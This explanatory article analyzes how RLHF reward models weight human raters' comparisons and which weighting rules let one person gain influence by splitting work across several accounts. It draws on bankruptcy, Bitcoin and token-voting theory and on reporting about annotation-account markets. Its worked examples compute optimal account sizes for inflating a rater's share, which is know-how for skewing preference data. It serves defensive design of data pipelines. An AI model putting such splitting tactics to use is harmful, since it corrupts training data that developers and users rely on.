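# How weighting and normalizing raters in RLHF data rewards extra accounts

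## From many raters' judgments to one reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's opinions of the models' answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes three steps. First, a developer trains a language model to follow instructions. Next, the developer asks people which of two answers to the same prompt is better, and uses their choices to train a reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score. Finally, the developer adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher. Developers use this method because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, but most people can tell which of two answers they prefer.

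Raters are also called annotators, labelers or crowdworkers. Most of them work through an online platform, and the developer sees each one as an account. Usually each account belongs to a different person, but sometimes one person holds several. How much influence that person gains depends on how the developer combines the judgments. Some methods give no extra influence, while others multiply the person's influence by the number of accounts.

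### From comparisons to scores

A comparison consists of a prompt, two responses and a record of which response the rater chose. Developers usually turn comparisons into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired contests. It assumes that every response has a hidden strength p, and that the chance of a judge preferring response A to response B is A's share of their combined strength:

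P(A over B) = p(A) / (p(A) + p(B))

Strengths have to be positive, which is awkward for a computer to learn, so developers write each strength as e^r, where the score r can be any number. The formula then becomes

P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Two equal scores give a probability of 50%. A lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. Only the difference matters, so adding ten points to every score doesn't change any probability.

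The reward model is typically a language model with one small extra layer that outputs a single number. Training adjusts it until its scores give high probability to the choices that raters made. The loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, is for each comparison

−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

If the reward model scores the two responses equally, the loss is 0.69. The loss falls to 0.13 if the model scores the chosen response two points higher than the other, and rises to 2.13 if it scores it two points lower. The pooled loss is the average loss over every comparison in the dataset.

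Each comparison pushes the chosen response's score up relative to the other's, and the push is stronger when the model gave that choice a lower probability. Training settles where the pushes cancel. If raters compare the same two responses 100 times and choose A 70 times, this happens when the model gives A a 70% chance, which means a score difference of log(70/30), or about 0.85. The result is the same whether 70 people chose A once each or one person chose it 70 times.

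The formula for the loss doesn't take into account who made each choice. Lambert's sample code computes the loss in one line, from the prompt with its chosen response and the prompt with its rejected response, and has no input for the rater. Many interfaces also let raters mark how strongly they prefer a response, but developers commonly reduce the mark to a plain choice. For the data behind an early Anthropic assistant, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) reported in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that they discarded the comparisons with the weakest preferences and treated all the rest as binary and of equal weight. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, note that the datasets open to analysis typically hold prompts, responses and labels, often with timestamps, while rater IDs "may be available,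 but not reliably."

Counting every comparison once still gives people different weights. Let rater i supply mᵢ of the N comparisons, and let Lᵢ be the average loss on that rater's own comparisons. Regrouping the sum by rater gives

pooled loss = Σ (mᵢ / N) × Lᵢ

A rater who supplies 5% of the comparisons therefore holds 5% of the objective.

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, proved a stronger result about the finished model. They call training on pooled labels without regard to who produced them "anonymous RLHF." They show that the resulting model has, on average, the same effect on people's welfare as a lottery that draws one labeler at random for each query, in proportion to the labelers' shares of the labels on that query, and answers as that labeler would. The proof assumes that each person's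 preferences are a weighted sum of a fixed set of features, and that users ask the same mix of queries that the labelers saw. The first assumption is strict, since it fits a model in which only the last layer learns and is an approximation when training changes the whole network. The lottery is still a useful picture of what pooling does. Developers who never think about weights still set them "implicitly through who enters the labeling pool," as Wojtowicz and colleagues put it.

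*Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) uses voting theory to reach a related result. When annotators differ in ways that the reward model's inputs don't capture, standard training amounts to a Borda count, an election rule that ranks each option by how well it does on average against the others. On that reading, each comparison is a partial ballot, and a rater who makes more comparisons submits more of them.

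Wojtowicz and colleagues show that if labelers always choose the response they prefer, with no random error, pooling is strategyproof, meaning that no labeler can get a model they like better by reporting false preferences. This fails when labels are noisy, because a labeler then gains by appearing more decided than they are. Even without noise, the theorem takes the list of labelers and their weights as given, so it does not cover a person who joins the list twice, even if that person answers every comparison truthfully.

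### Where accounts come back in

The pooled loss has no term for the account, but developers still work with accounts outside the loss when they sample raters, weight them, rescale their scores or filter them out.

Sampling determines whose comparisons enter the data. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) presents Community Alignment, an open preference dataset that researchers at Meta collected in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The full dataset has 3,603 annotators. The researchers also built subsets balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, which together include 2,215 annotators. A developer who trains only on these subsets gives every account outside them a weight of zero.

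A developer can also weight each account, for instance so that all accounts count equally however many comparisons they made. A weight function is enough to describe such a rule. It gives an account's total weight for any number of comparisons.

When raters give scores, say from 1 to 5, instead of choosing between two responses, one rater may give many fives and another almost none. To make their scores comparable, a developer may subtract each account's average score and divide by the spread of its scores. Both numbers are calculated per account, so they can change when one person splits their work between two accounts.

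Filtering removes accounts whose work looks bad. Zhang and colleagues had every annotator first complete ten training tasks. In that phase, 9.4% of the tasks were attention tests, in which only one response was relevant to the prompt, and anyone who failed two or more was removed. Over the whole project, they removed more than 350 annotators for failing quality or performance checks. Errors are counted per account, so whether a person's mistakes lead to removal can depend on how many accounts they are spread across.

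In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on whether content was harmful for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. Even if a team uses an unweighted pooled loss, its choice of which accounts to keep can change what the reward model learns.

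Little is known about which of these steps the leading developers take today. Lambert calls the collection of preference data one of the most opaque parts of the process, and says that, as of 2026, no open model has come with both fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. The published figures come from research datasets and older company papers.

### How unequal the contributions are

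Those figures show that raters differ a good deal in how much data they supply. Zhang and colleagues compare Community Alignment with two earlier datasets: PRISM, which is largely conversations about values, and the helpfulness and harmlessness data that Anthropic released in 2022. The averages below come from dividing their totals.

| Dataset | Comparisons | Annotators | Average per annotator | Median per annotator |
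|---|---|---|---|---|
| Community Alignment | 233,319 | 3,603 | 65 | 67 |
| PRISM | 27,172 | 1,500 | 18 | 19 |
| Anthropic, 2022 | 169,352 | 115 | 1,473 | Unknown |

In Community Alignment, the median annotator completed 26 conversations and 67 comparisons, a little under 0.03% of the dataset. The distribution has a long tail, and the busiest annotator completed 249 conversations. Each conversation had two to four turns with a choice at each turn, so that person would have made roughly 500 to 1,000 comparisons. The pooled loss therefore gives the busiest annotator about 7 to 15 times the median annotator's weight, but with thousands of raters, this is still less than half a percent of the total.

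The Anthropic data were collected earlier, from a much smaller workforce. Bai and colleagues report that at the start roughly 20 prolific crowdworkers produced about 80% of the data. They built up a group of around 30 "select" workers from the best of their workforce. About half came from Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and half from Mechanical Turk (MTurk), Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, but the MTurk workers usually supplied 80–85% of the comparisons that the select group made in a week.

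Bai and colleagues attribute this to the MTurk workers' willingness to take on more tasks and to how they were paid. MTurk paid by the task, which rewarded quick conversations, while Upwork workers could be paid by the hour. If we treat the halves as exactly equal, the average MTurk worker supplied four to six times as many comparisons as the average Upwork worker. Every comparison had equal weight, so the average MTurk worker also had four to six times the influence on the reward model. It seems unlikely that anyone at Anthropic intended this difference, which resulted from the payment scheme.

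Outsiders cannot undo that weighting because the published files do not separate the comparisons by rater. Zhang and colleagues note that most of the comparisons come from 28 of the 115 annotators.

### Two reasons to hold several accounts

A person might open extra accounts to gain influence over the model. Someone with strong views on how a chatbot should discuss religion, or a company that wants its product recommended, would care about the total weight of their judgments and would make them all favor the same outcome.

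The other reason is money. A second account may bring more tasks, a higher rate of pay, or a way around a limit on how much work one account can do. Someone with this motive has no stake in which response wins. The two motives call for different remedies, because changing the weighting formula can remove the gain in influence but doesn't change what a worker earns by the task or by the hour.

AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* provides direct evidence for the second motive. Two reporters, Michael Bird and Nathan Schepers, went undercover to investigate the trade in annotation accounts. In Facebook and WhatsApp groups, they met people who wanted to buy, sell or rent accounts, most often on Outlier, a platform owned by the data company Scale AI. One seller offered them an Outlier account for $70 and said it paid $35 an hour. They paid the $70 and then another $30 that the seller asked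 for, but they refused to pay a further $50 and never received the account. Another contact, who said he managed a team of workers in Kenya, complained that Outlier had blocked his 40 accounts.

The trade in accounts depends on Outlier setting its rates by country, so that an account registered in a rich country earns more for the same task. The reporters found that Indian accounts attracted little interest because Indian rates are low. Some account holders in Europe and North America let someone abroad do all the work on their account and split the wage. One Kenyan worker said that the owner of a Canadian account gave him half.

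Most of this rests on chats with strangers who had reasons to exaggerate, and at least one of them was running a swindle. The figure of 40 accounts is one man's claim. The investigation does establish that a market exists and that its participants talk about wages. It also found the reverse of the extra-accounts problem, with several members of a family sharing a single login.

Outlier's *Community Guidelines*, which also cover Remotasks and Scale AI's other platforms, forbid workers to create multiple accounts, share their login details, or buy or sell accounts. They also ban exploiting the platform to "artificially inflate pay." Workers who break the rules may lose access to tasks or have their accounts disabled. Outlier told AlgorithmWatch that every contributor must pass identity verification and that it investigates suspicious accounts and deactivates them where necessary. It gave no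 direct answer when asked whether it could be sure that the person who signed up was the person doing the work.

All of this evidence suggests that people hold extra accounts for income, and none of it shows anyone using them to steer a model. But a person who holds five accounts purely for the money still brings one set of tastes and habits into the data under five names, and a developer who counts accounts will mistake them for five people.

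### A running example

A small example dataset allows a numerical comparison of the rules. In it, 99 people each have one account and make 60 comparisons. One more person also has time for 60 comparisons, and can do them under one account or spread them over several. The dataset holds 6,000 comparisons either way. Dividing a fixed amount of work among accounts is called splitting. Because this person's total stays at 60, any gain comes from the additional accounts and not from extra work.

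Suppose every comparison sets a short answer against a long one, and the reward model learns only the difference between their scores. The 99 raters are evenly divided and choose the short answer in 2,970 of their 5,940 comparisons. The hundredth rater chooses it in all 60 of theirs. The short answer then wins 3,030 of 6,000 comparisons, or 50.5%, and the pooled loss is minimized at a score difference of log(3,030/2,970), which is about 0.02. Without the hundredth rater, the difference would be zero.

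If the same person does ten comparisons under each of six accounts, the developer sees 105 raters instead of 100. The short answer still wins 3,030 of 6,000 comparisons, the score difference is still 0.02, and the person's share of the objective is still 1%. Doing 120 comparisons would have raised that share to 120 out of 6,060, or just under 2%, regardless of the number of accounts.

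## A test for any rule: how weight grows with work

In the running example, the hundredth rater holds 1% of the pooled loss whether they work under one account or six. Most other weighting rules lack this property. A simple way to find out which rules have it is to write each one as a weight function, w(m), the total weight that a developer gives to an account with m comparisons. If account i has mᵢ comparisons and an average loss of Lᵢ on them, training minimizes

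weighted loss = Σ w(mᵢ) × Lᵢ / Σ w(mᵢ)

If an account with m comparisons has total weight w(m), each comparison has weight w(m)/m. Setting w(m) = m gives every comparison the same weight, which is the pooled loss. Setting w(m) = 1 gives every account the same weight, however many comparisons it contains. Doubling w for every account changes nothing, because only each account's share of the total weight matters.

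### Splitting and merging

Suppose a person makes a + b comparisons. Under one account their weight is w(a + b), and under two accounts it is w(a) + w(b). If everyone else's accounts weigh R in total, a person with weight W holds a share of W / (W + R), and this share rises whenever W does. So it is enough to compare the two weights. Splitting pays when

w(a) + w(b) > w(a + b)

and merging pays when the inequality points the other way. Merging can mean that one person keeps all their work in a single account, or that several people work under one login, as AlgorithmWatch's reporters found some families doing.

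A rule is neutral only if the two sides are equal for every a and b. Taking a = b = 1 gives w(2) = 2w(1). Adding one more comparison gives w(3) = w(2) + w(1) = 3w(1), and so on up to w(m) = m × w(1), so weight must be proportional to work.

A rule whose weight grows in a straight line still rewards extra accounts if the line starts above zero. Suppose a developer gives every account a bonus equal to ten comparisons, so that w(m) = m + 10. The hundredth rater's 60 comparisons weigh 70 in one account but 120 when split across six accounts of ten, because the person collects the bonus six times. Their share of the total weight rises from 1% to 1.7%.

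### The best size for an account

When splitting pays, the next question for the person is how far to take it. If they divide M comparisons into accounts of size m, they have M/m accounts, and their total weight is

(M/m) × w(m) = M × w(m)/m

M is fixed, so the best account size is the m that maximizes w(m)/m, the weight of each comparison. Mixing sizes cannot do better, because no comparison can weigh more than this maximum. The person may fall slightly short of that maximum if the best size does not divide M exactly.

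If the weight per comparison, w(m)/m, always falls as accounts grow, a rater gets the most total weight by putting each comparison in a separate account. If it always rises, a single account is best. Other rules have a best size in between. Suppose a developer ignores accounts with fewer than ten comparisons and gives the rest a weight of √m. Two accounts with five comparisons each get no weight, so merging them increases the total. Splitting a larger account also increases the total if each new account has at least ten comparisons, so the best size is exactly ten. Sixty comparisons get a weight of 7.7 in one account and a total of 19.0 in six accounts of ten.

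### Four rules in the running example

The table applies four weight functions to the hundredth rater. With a single account, this rater's share is 1% and the score difference is 0.02 under all four, as under the pooled loss.

| Weight function | Weight as one account of 60 | Weight as six accounts of 10 | Share with six accounts | Score difference with six accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, w(m) = 1 | 1 | 6 | 5.7% | 0.11 |
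| Square root, w(m) = √m | 7.7 | 19.0 | 2.4% | 0.05 |
| Linear, w(m) = m | 60 | 60 | 1.0% | 0.02 |
| Squared, w(m) = m² | 3,600 | 600 | 0.17% | 0.003 |

All four weights have the form w(m) = m^p. Splitting the same work equally among k accounts multiplies its total weight by k^(1−p). This factor is k for constant weight, √k for square-root weight, 1 for linear weight and 1/k for squared weight.

Setting an account's weight to the square of its number of comparisons suits a developer who trusts experienced raters more, because each comparison counts for more as the account makes more of them. Raters can't gain weight by splitting their work across accounts, but they can gain it by sharing one. Two people who each make 60 comparisons have a combined weight of 7,200 with separate accounts and 14,400 with a shared account.

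Square-root weight is a compromise between counting accounts and counting comparisons. Machine learning engineers often use a similar rule for datasets in which some categories are much rarer than others. They weight each example by one over the square root of its category's frequency, so a category's total weight grows with the square root of its size. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) note in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* that several earlier studies found this a robust choice. Unlike a category, however, a rater can gain weight by splitting their work across two accounts.

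The most thorough study of what happens next concerns votes in cryptocurrency projects. Many of these projects let token holders vote on how to run them, with one vote per token. To limit the power of the richest holders, some designers have proposed giving each wallet votes equal to the square root of its balance. *Concave is the New Linear* (Bennett, Vander Vos and colleagues, 2026) analyzes this proposal and a wider class of rules under which each additional token in a wallet adds less voting power than the one before. Under any such rule, a holder with a given number of wallets gets the most votes by dividing the tokens equally among them. Raters likewise get the most weight by dividing their comparisons equally among their accounts. Under square-root weight, 60 comparisons divided between two accounts weigh 10.2 in total when split into 50 and 10, and 11.0 when split into 30 and 30.

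Defenders of square-root voting had argued that the cost of creating and using wallets would be enough protection. If each wallet costs c tokens, an attacker gets the most votes for their tokens by giving each wallet the balance x that maximizes f(x) / (x + c), where f(x) is the number of votes that wallet gets. For the square root, the best balance equals the cost of the wallet, x = c.

An annotation platform imposes a similar burden if each new account has to complete training tasks first. Zhang and colleagues required ten. If those ten don't count toward the data, and the hundredth rater has time for 60 tasks in all, one account yields 50 useful comparisons and a weight of 7.1. Three accounts, with ten useful comparisons each, yield a total weight of 9.5, while two or four accounts would yield 8.9. The training tasks greatly reduce the gain from extra accounts, since without them the person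 could have opened 60 accounts and reached a weight of 60.

The protection weakens for people who do more work. Someone with time for 6,000 tasks gets a weight of 77 from one account and 949 from 300 accounts, about twelve times as much. Bennett and colleagues proved that this is unavoidable. Under any rule that gives some wallet size a positive number of votes, a holder who can keep opening wallets at a fixed cost gains votes at least in proportion to their tokens. Square-root weighting therefore limits heavy raters only if they keep to one account, and it gives them a reason to open more.

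Bennett and colleagues also replayed 50 real votes from five projects. In Uniswap, matching the votes of everyone who took part would have cost an attacker $302.6 million on average under one vote per token. Under square-root voting, it would have cost about $75,000 spread across many wallets, while the same money in one wallet would have bought only 0.38% of the votes needed. Those amounts are a poor guide to annotation, because anyone can open a wallet for the price of a transaction, while a platform like Outlier checks identities. The algebra is the same in both cases, but the cost of an account differs.

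### Creditors and miners

Economists first studied splitting in bankruptcy, where a court must divide an estate too small to cover its debts. A creditor might break one claim into several and assign them to fictitious people. According to *Bankruptcy Rules for Strategic Agents* (Zumer, Segal-Halevi and Sarne, 2026), O'Neill proved in 1982 that only proportional division removes every gain from splitting or merging claims, given basic conditions such as symmetry and continuity. De Frutos treated splitting and merging separately in 1999.

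Two creditors each claim 100 from an estate worth 100. Any rule that treats equal claims equally gives them 50 each. If one creditor splits their claim into two claims of 50, a rule that pays every claim the same amount, up to its size, gives each of the three claims 33.3, so the splitter collects 66.7. A rule that makes every claim lose the same amount gives the splitter only 33.3, and proportional division still gives them 50. Schlegel (2026), in *Bi-Compositional Division Rules*, found a continuous family of rules that runs from equal payments to equal losses, with proportional division in the middle. Nobody gains by merging claims under the rules on the equal-payments side, and nobody gains by splitting them under the rules on the equal-losses side. Only the proportional rule has both properties.

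The bankruptcy rules are more general than a weight function, because a creditor's payout can depend on everyone else's claims in complicated ways. A developer could likewise make an account's weight depend on how much work the other accounts have done. The simple test above does not cover such rules, but a theorem about Bitcoin does.

Bitcoin is a digital currency, and computers called miners maintain its record of transactions. Miners compete to solve a puzzle by guessing, and the first to succeed adds the next block of transactions and collects a reward. Chen, Papadimitriou and Roughgarden (2019), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Block Rewards*, asked what other ways of sharing the reward would be possible. In their model, each miner contributes some amount of computing power, and an allocation rule turns the full list of contributions into a list of expected rewards, none of them negative.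 They impose four conditions:

- Symmetry: a miner's reward depends on the contributions and not on anyone's name.
- Budget balance: the rewards add up to exactly one block reward.
- Sybil-proofness: no miner gains by dividing their computing power among several accounts. ("Sybil" is computer scientists' word for a fake identity.)
- Weak collusion-proofness: no group of miners can combine into one account, share its reward in proportion to their computing power, and all come out ahead.

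Chen and colleagues prove that only one rule meets all four conditions. It gives each miner a share of the reward equal to their share of the total computing power, as Bitcoin already does on average.

The proof starts with the case where every miner has one unit of power, so symmetry and budget balance require equal rewards. Suppose instead that three miners have 3, 1 and 1 units. If the largest miner split into three one-unit accounts, there would be five equal accounts, each getting a fifth of the reward, so the largest miner's accounts would collect 3/5 in total. If the largest miner got less than 3/5 without splitting, they would gain by splitting, which violates sybil-proofness. If they got more, the three small accounts would gain by combining, which violates collusion-proofness. So the largest miner must get exactly 3/5. Repeating the argument while adding large miners one at a time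 covers every other case.

Two of their examples show that the theorem needs both of the last two conditions. The first shares the reward in proportion to the square of each miner's power. Nobody gains by splitting, but if two of four equal miners combine, their joint share rises from 1/2 to 2/3. The second uses the square root of each miner's power. Nobody gains by combining, but if two miners have four units each and one splits into four equal accounts, that miner's share rises from 1/2 to 2/3. Leshno and Strack (2020), in *Bitcoin*, reached the same conclusion from three axioms: miners are anonymous, have no incentive to consolidate, and have no incentive to assume several identities.

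If the system may keep part of the reward, slightly more rules are possible. Chen and colleagues then strengthen the collusion condition so that no group can combine in a way that helps some members and hurts none. The remaining rules still divide the payout in proportion to power, but the payout itself may grow with the total power in the system. A reward model can behave similarly if its training includes a fixed penalty for moving away from its starting point. With N comparisons and a penalty weighted as λ comparisons, a rater who made m of the comparisons accounts for m/(N + λ) of the objective, which is still proportional to m.

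### From weight to influence

The theorem applies to raters if comparisons take the place of computing power and a share of the training objective takes the place of the reward. The conditions still make sense: the developer ignores names, the shares add up to one, and nobody gains weight by dividing or combining accounts. A developer who isn't worried about people sharing a login can drop the condition on combining accounts, but the remaining conditions also allow rules such as squared weight, which favor whoever does the most comparisons.

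Some parts of the mining setting don't carry over to raters. Chen and colleagues also show that if miners dislike risk, no rule that pays anything can meet the conditions, because a small miner who wins the whole reward once in many years would rather join a pool and earn a steady income. A rater's weight involves no such gamble. Raters can also click through comparisons without reading them and still get the same count, while a miner cannot fake computing power for long.

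A more basic difference is that a miner can spend a reward, while a share of a training objective is useful only for its effect on the model. Gafni, Lavi and Tennenholtz (2021) show in *Worst-case Bounds on Power vs. Proportion in Weighted Voting Games* that voters with very different weights can have equal power. If a motion needs 100 votes, and one party has 99 and another has one, they are equally powerful because neither can pass anything alone. They also note that a party that splits may have no more influence over decisions than before, since its parts still vote together, but may be able to extract more in return for its votes.

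Under proportional weight, splitting work across accounts doesn't change the weight of any comparison. The training objective therefore stays exactly the same, and so does the trained model, however complicated it is to work out how weights affect behavior. This assumes that the developer doesn't use accounts anywhere else, for example to filter or rescale the data.

Under the other rules, the test shows who gains weight, but the size of the effect on the model is harder to predict. For small changes in weight, the effect is roughly proportional to the change. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025) measures a training example's influence on a reward model by how fast the model changes when the example's weight changes very slightly. In the running example, a person with share s produces a score difference of log((1 + s)/(1 − s)), which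 is close to 2s when s is small.

The last step of RLHF, training the language model against the reward model, is far from proportional. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, derived what happens if that step runs to its optimum. Suppose a fraction p of raters prefer one of two answers. The language model then gives that answer with a probability proportional to

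(its original probability) × p^(1/β)

where β sets how strongly training penalizes departures from the original model. Slocum and colleagues report that developers usually choose a β between 0.01 and 0.1. At β = 0.1, an 80% majority among raters gets its way 99.9999% of the time.

A small change in a rater's share of the weight matters a great deal when raters are closely divided. Suppose the original language model gives the short and long answers equally often. The hundredth rater's 1% share raises the short answer's weighted share of the raters' choices only from 50% to 50.5%, but the trained model gives the short answer 55% of the time at β = 0.1 and 88% of the time at β = 0.01. With six accounts at β = 0.1, the model gives the short answer 62% of the time under square-root weight and 76% under constant weight. If the other 99 people had chosen the short answer only 20% of the time, the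 same 1% share would have raised the model's frequency of short answers from about 0.0001% to 0.00016% at β = 0.1. Real training stops short of the optimum, so these figures are rough upper limits.

Weights can also matter less than they seem to. Zhao and Thrampoulidis trained a small network to recognize four handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with ten each. With ordinary training, the network first learned to tell the common digits apart, and took 183 steps to separate the rare ones. When they gave the rare digits more weight, the network had made balanced progress on all four by step 70. They then analyzed a simplified network and found that the weights changed only the speed of learning. The weighted and unweighted versions ended in the same place because the network was flexible enough to fit every label.

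A reward model might behave similarly if each prompt goes to a single rater and training runs long enough. When raters disagree about the same two responses, no model can fit all the labels, so the weights still determine the compromise.

### Splitting old work and adding new work

So far the person's total work has been fixed. Proportional weight is split-neutral, meaning that dividing this work among accounts doesn't change the person's influence. But a person can still gain influence by doing more work. If the hundredth rater makes 600 comparisons instead of 60, their share rises from 1% to 9.2%, and the score difference rises from 0.02 to 0.18.

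Voting theorists use a stricter standard, which rules this out. *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting* (Wagman and Conitzer, 2008) defines a rule as false-name-proof if no one benefits from casting additional votes. Even a simple majority vote between two options fails, because a second vote for your favorite can break a tie. Some authors distinguish between additional votes that are all the same and additional votes that differ, and *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation* (2025) reserves "strongly false-name-proof" for rules that withstand both.

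Chen and colleagues define sybil-proofness by comparing one account with several that together contain no more work. In an election, by contrast, each false name adds a vote. Extra annotation accounts can fit either case, because a person may move existing work into one or use it to do work that a limit on their first account would have prevented.

Suppose the hundredth rater makes 600 comparisons and spreads them over ten accounts of 60, so that each account looks like an ordinary rater's. Any rule based only on the number of comparisons per account will then count this person as ten of 109 ordinary raters, with 9.2% of the weight. In a single account, the same 600 comparisons would get 1% under constant weight, 3.1% under square-root weight, 9.2% under linear weight and 50.3% under squared weight. Under square-root weight, the rater could raise their share to 19.8% by using 60 accounts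 of ten comparisons each.

Proportional weight therefore makes influence depend only on work, and someone with strong views and plenty of time may not mind doing the work. The standard definition of false-name-proofness assumes that extra votes require no effort or expense. Wagman and Conitzer show that much more responsive voting rules become possible once each additional vote requires some. Every honest comparison takes effort, since the rater has to read two responses before choosing.

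## Equal weight per rater

A developer who wants every rater to count the same, however much work each one does, can divide the loss on each comparison by the number of comparisons in its account. With n accounts and mᵢ comparisons in account i, training then minimizes

equal-weight loss = (1/n) × Σᵢ [(1/mᵢ) × (total loss on account i's comparisons)]

The part in square brackets is the account's average loss, Lᵢ, so each account gets 1/n of the total weight in the objective. This is the constant weight function, w(m) = 1. A comparison from an account with 600 comparisons counts a tenth as much as one from an account with 60.

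Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) trained language models with this division in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*. They also describe a sampling method in which the developer picks a rater at random, then picks one of that rater's comparisons at random and trains on it. On average this produces the same objective, which they call "one person, one voice."

Developers already give equal weight to prompts in a similar way. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, raters ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs. The developers averaged the loss over the pairs from each prompt because, as Lambert explains, prompts with more responses would otherwise dominate it.

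The division also makes a rater's influence independent of how the developer counts comparisons. In the PRISM dataset, raters scored several responses at each turn of a conversation, and Sana and colleagues turned every pair with unequal scores into a comparison. A rater who gives four responses four different scores supplies six comparisons, while a rater who scores one highest and the other three equally supplies three. The pooled loss would give the first rater twice the weight for the same turn.

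### Why count raters equally

The usual argument for equal weight is that a developer wants to know what a population prefers, and the raters are a sample of it. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) defines the correct answer to "how often do people prefer B to A?" as the average of the annotators' probabilities of choosing B. If a developer draws m annotators independently and asks each once, the fraction who choose B is an unbiased estimate of that average, p, and the estimate's variance is p(1 − p)/m.

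Five hundred comparisons from one annotator are less representative than one comparison from each of 500 annotators. Suppose 10 raters supply 550 comparisons each and 90 supply 50 each. If the ten busy raters choose the short answer 70% of the time and the others 50%, support for the short answer is 61% in the pooled data but 52% when averaged over raters. Collecting more data in the same way would not correct the difference.

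Unequal volume does harm even if the busy raters have no particular leaning as a group. Let each rater have their own rate of choosing the short answer, and let these rates vary around the population's average with variance τ². If rater i holds a share sᵢ of the weight, the variance that this adds to the weighted average is

τ² × Σ sᵢ²

With n equally weighted raters, it would be τ²/n. The two are equal when n is

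effective number of raters = 1 / Σ sᵢ²

In the example, each busy rater holds 5.5% of the weight and each of the others holds 0.5%. The sum of squared shares is 10 × 0.055² + 90 × 0.005² = 0.0325, and 1/0.0325 is about 31. Although the developer recruited 100 raters, pooling by volume therefore represents the population only as well as 31 equally weighted raters would.

Survey statisticians call this formula Kish's effective sample size. *weightflow* (2026), a paper on survey software, writes it as n / (1 + CV²), where CV is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean. In the example, the comparisons per rater have a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 150, which gives 100 / (1 + 1.5²), again about 31. *balance* (2023) notes that Kish's calculation assumes no correlation between the weights and the answers, so it leaves out the bias that arises when busy raters' tastes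 differ from those of other raters. *RGDT-Bench* (2026) uses the same measure to show how concentrated its training weights for reward models are, though it counts responses rather than raters.

In the early Anthropic data, about 20 crowdworkers at first produced about 80% of the comparisons. If those 20 contributed equally, each had a 4% share, and their squared shares summed to 20 × 0.04² = 0.032. Unequal contributions would make the sum larger, so the effective number of raters was at most about 1/0.032 ≈ 31, however many people supplied the remaining 20%.

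Equal weight per rater doesn't account for how strongly people feel. Suppose two thirds of raters score answer A 1.5 points above answer B, and one third score B four points above A. B's average score is a third of a point higher. But under the Bradley-Terry model, the first group chooses A 82% of the time and the second chooses it 2% of the time, so A wins 55% of the equally weighted comparisons, and a single reward model ranks A first. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that no method can reliably learn the ranking by average score from comparisons without information about the annotators. A developer who wants that ranking needs to do more than reweight, such as fit a model for each rater.

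### What extra accounts gain

In the sampling version of equal weight, each account is a ticket in a lottery, and a person with k accounts holds k tickets. In the running example, with 99 other raters who have one account each, that person's share of the weight is

k / (99 + k)

The table shows what the hundredth rater gains by dividing the same 60 comparisons among more accounts.

| Accounts | Comparisons per account | Share of the weight | Score difference |
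|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 1.0% | 0.02 |
| 5 | 12 | 4.8% | 0.10 |
| 10 | 6 | 9.2% | 0.18 |
| 60 | 1 | 37.7% | 0.79 |

Each new account gives a person nearly as much influence as a new rater would have, even if the account submits only one comparison. The person's total weight is then limited only by how many comparisons they have time to make.

In a larger dataset, each account has less weight, but a rater can still gain weight by using more accounts. Community Alignment, a dataset from Zhang and colleagues, has 3,603 annotators, so equal weight would give each about 0.03% of the total. The median annotator made 67 comparisons and could reach 1.8% by submitting each one from a separate account. The busiest annotator made perhaps 500 to 1,000 and could reach 12% to 22% the same way.

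A minimum number of comparisons per account limits the gain. If the developer ignores accounts with fewer than six comparisons, the hundredth rater does best with ten accounts of exactly six comparisons each, for a share of 9.2%. With eleven accounts, at least one would fall below the minimum.

A minimum of 30 comparisons per account would reduce the best split to two accounts and the share to 2.0%. But a high minimum also excludes honest people who did only a little work. The median PRISM annotator made 19 comparisons, so a minimum of 30 would exclude more than half of the annotators. People who do more work can also still split it across many accounts. With a minimum of six, someone who makes 600 comparisons can fill 100 accounts and hold half of the total weight.

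Some studies avoid reweighting by giving everyone the same amount of work. Before collecting their preference dataset, Zhang and colleagues ran a survey in which the polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people in five countries and showed each person 20 prompts. When everyone supplies the same number of judgments, the pooled and equal-weight losses are identical. A participant who managed to enroll twice would get another 20 prompts rather than splitting the original 20 between two accounts, and would therefore still count twice.

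### The efficient weight when raters differ

Equal weight has a statistical cost too, because it gives a rater with three comparisons as much say as a rater with 300, and three choices are a poor guide to anyone's taste. The best weight depends on two sources of error. Raters' underlying rates of choosing the short answer differ, with variance τ², and each individual choice varies around the rater's own rate, with variance σ². Averaging m choices reduces the second variance to σ²/m but leaves the first untouched. The weighted average over raters therefore has variance

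Σ sᵢ² × (τ² + σ²/mᵢ)

The shares that make this as small as possible are inversely proportional to each rater's own variance:

sᵢ ∝ 1 / (τ² + σ²/mᵢ)

Multiplying by τ², which is the same for everyone, turns this into a weight function:

w(m) = m / (m + λ), where λ = σ²/τ²

λ is the ratio of the variance within raters to the variance between them. When a rater's number of comparisons, m, is much smaller than λ, the rater's weight grows almost in proportion to m, as under the pooled loss. When m is much larger than λ, the weight levels off near 1, as under equal weight. A rater with λ comparisons gets a weight of 1/2.

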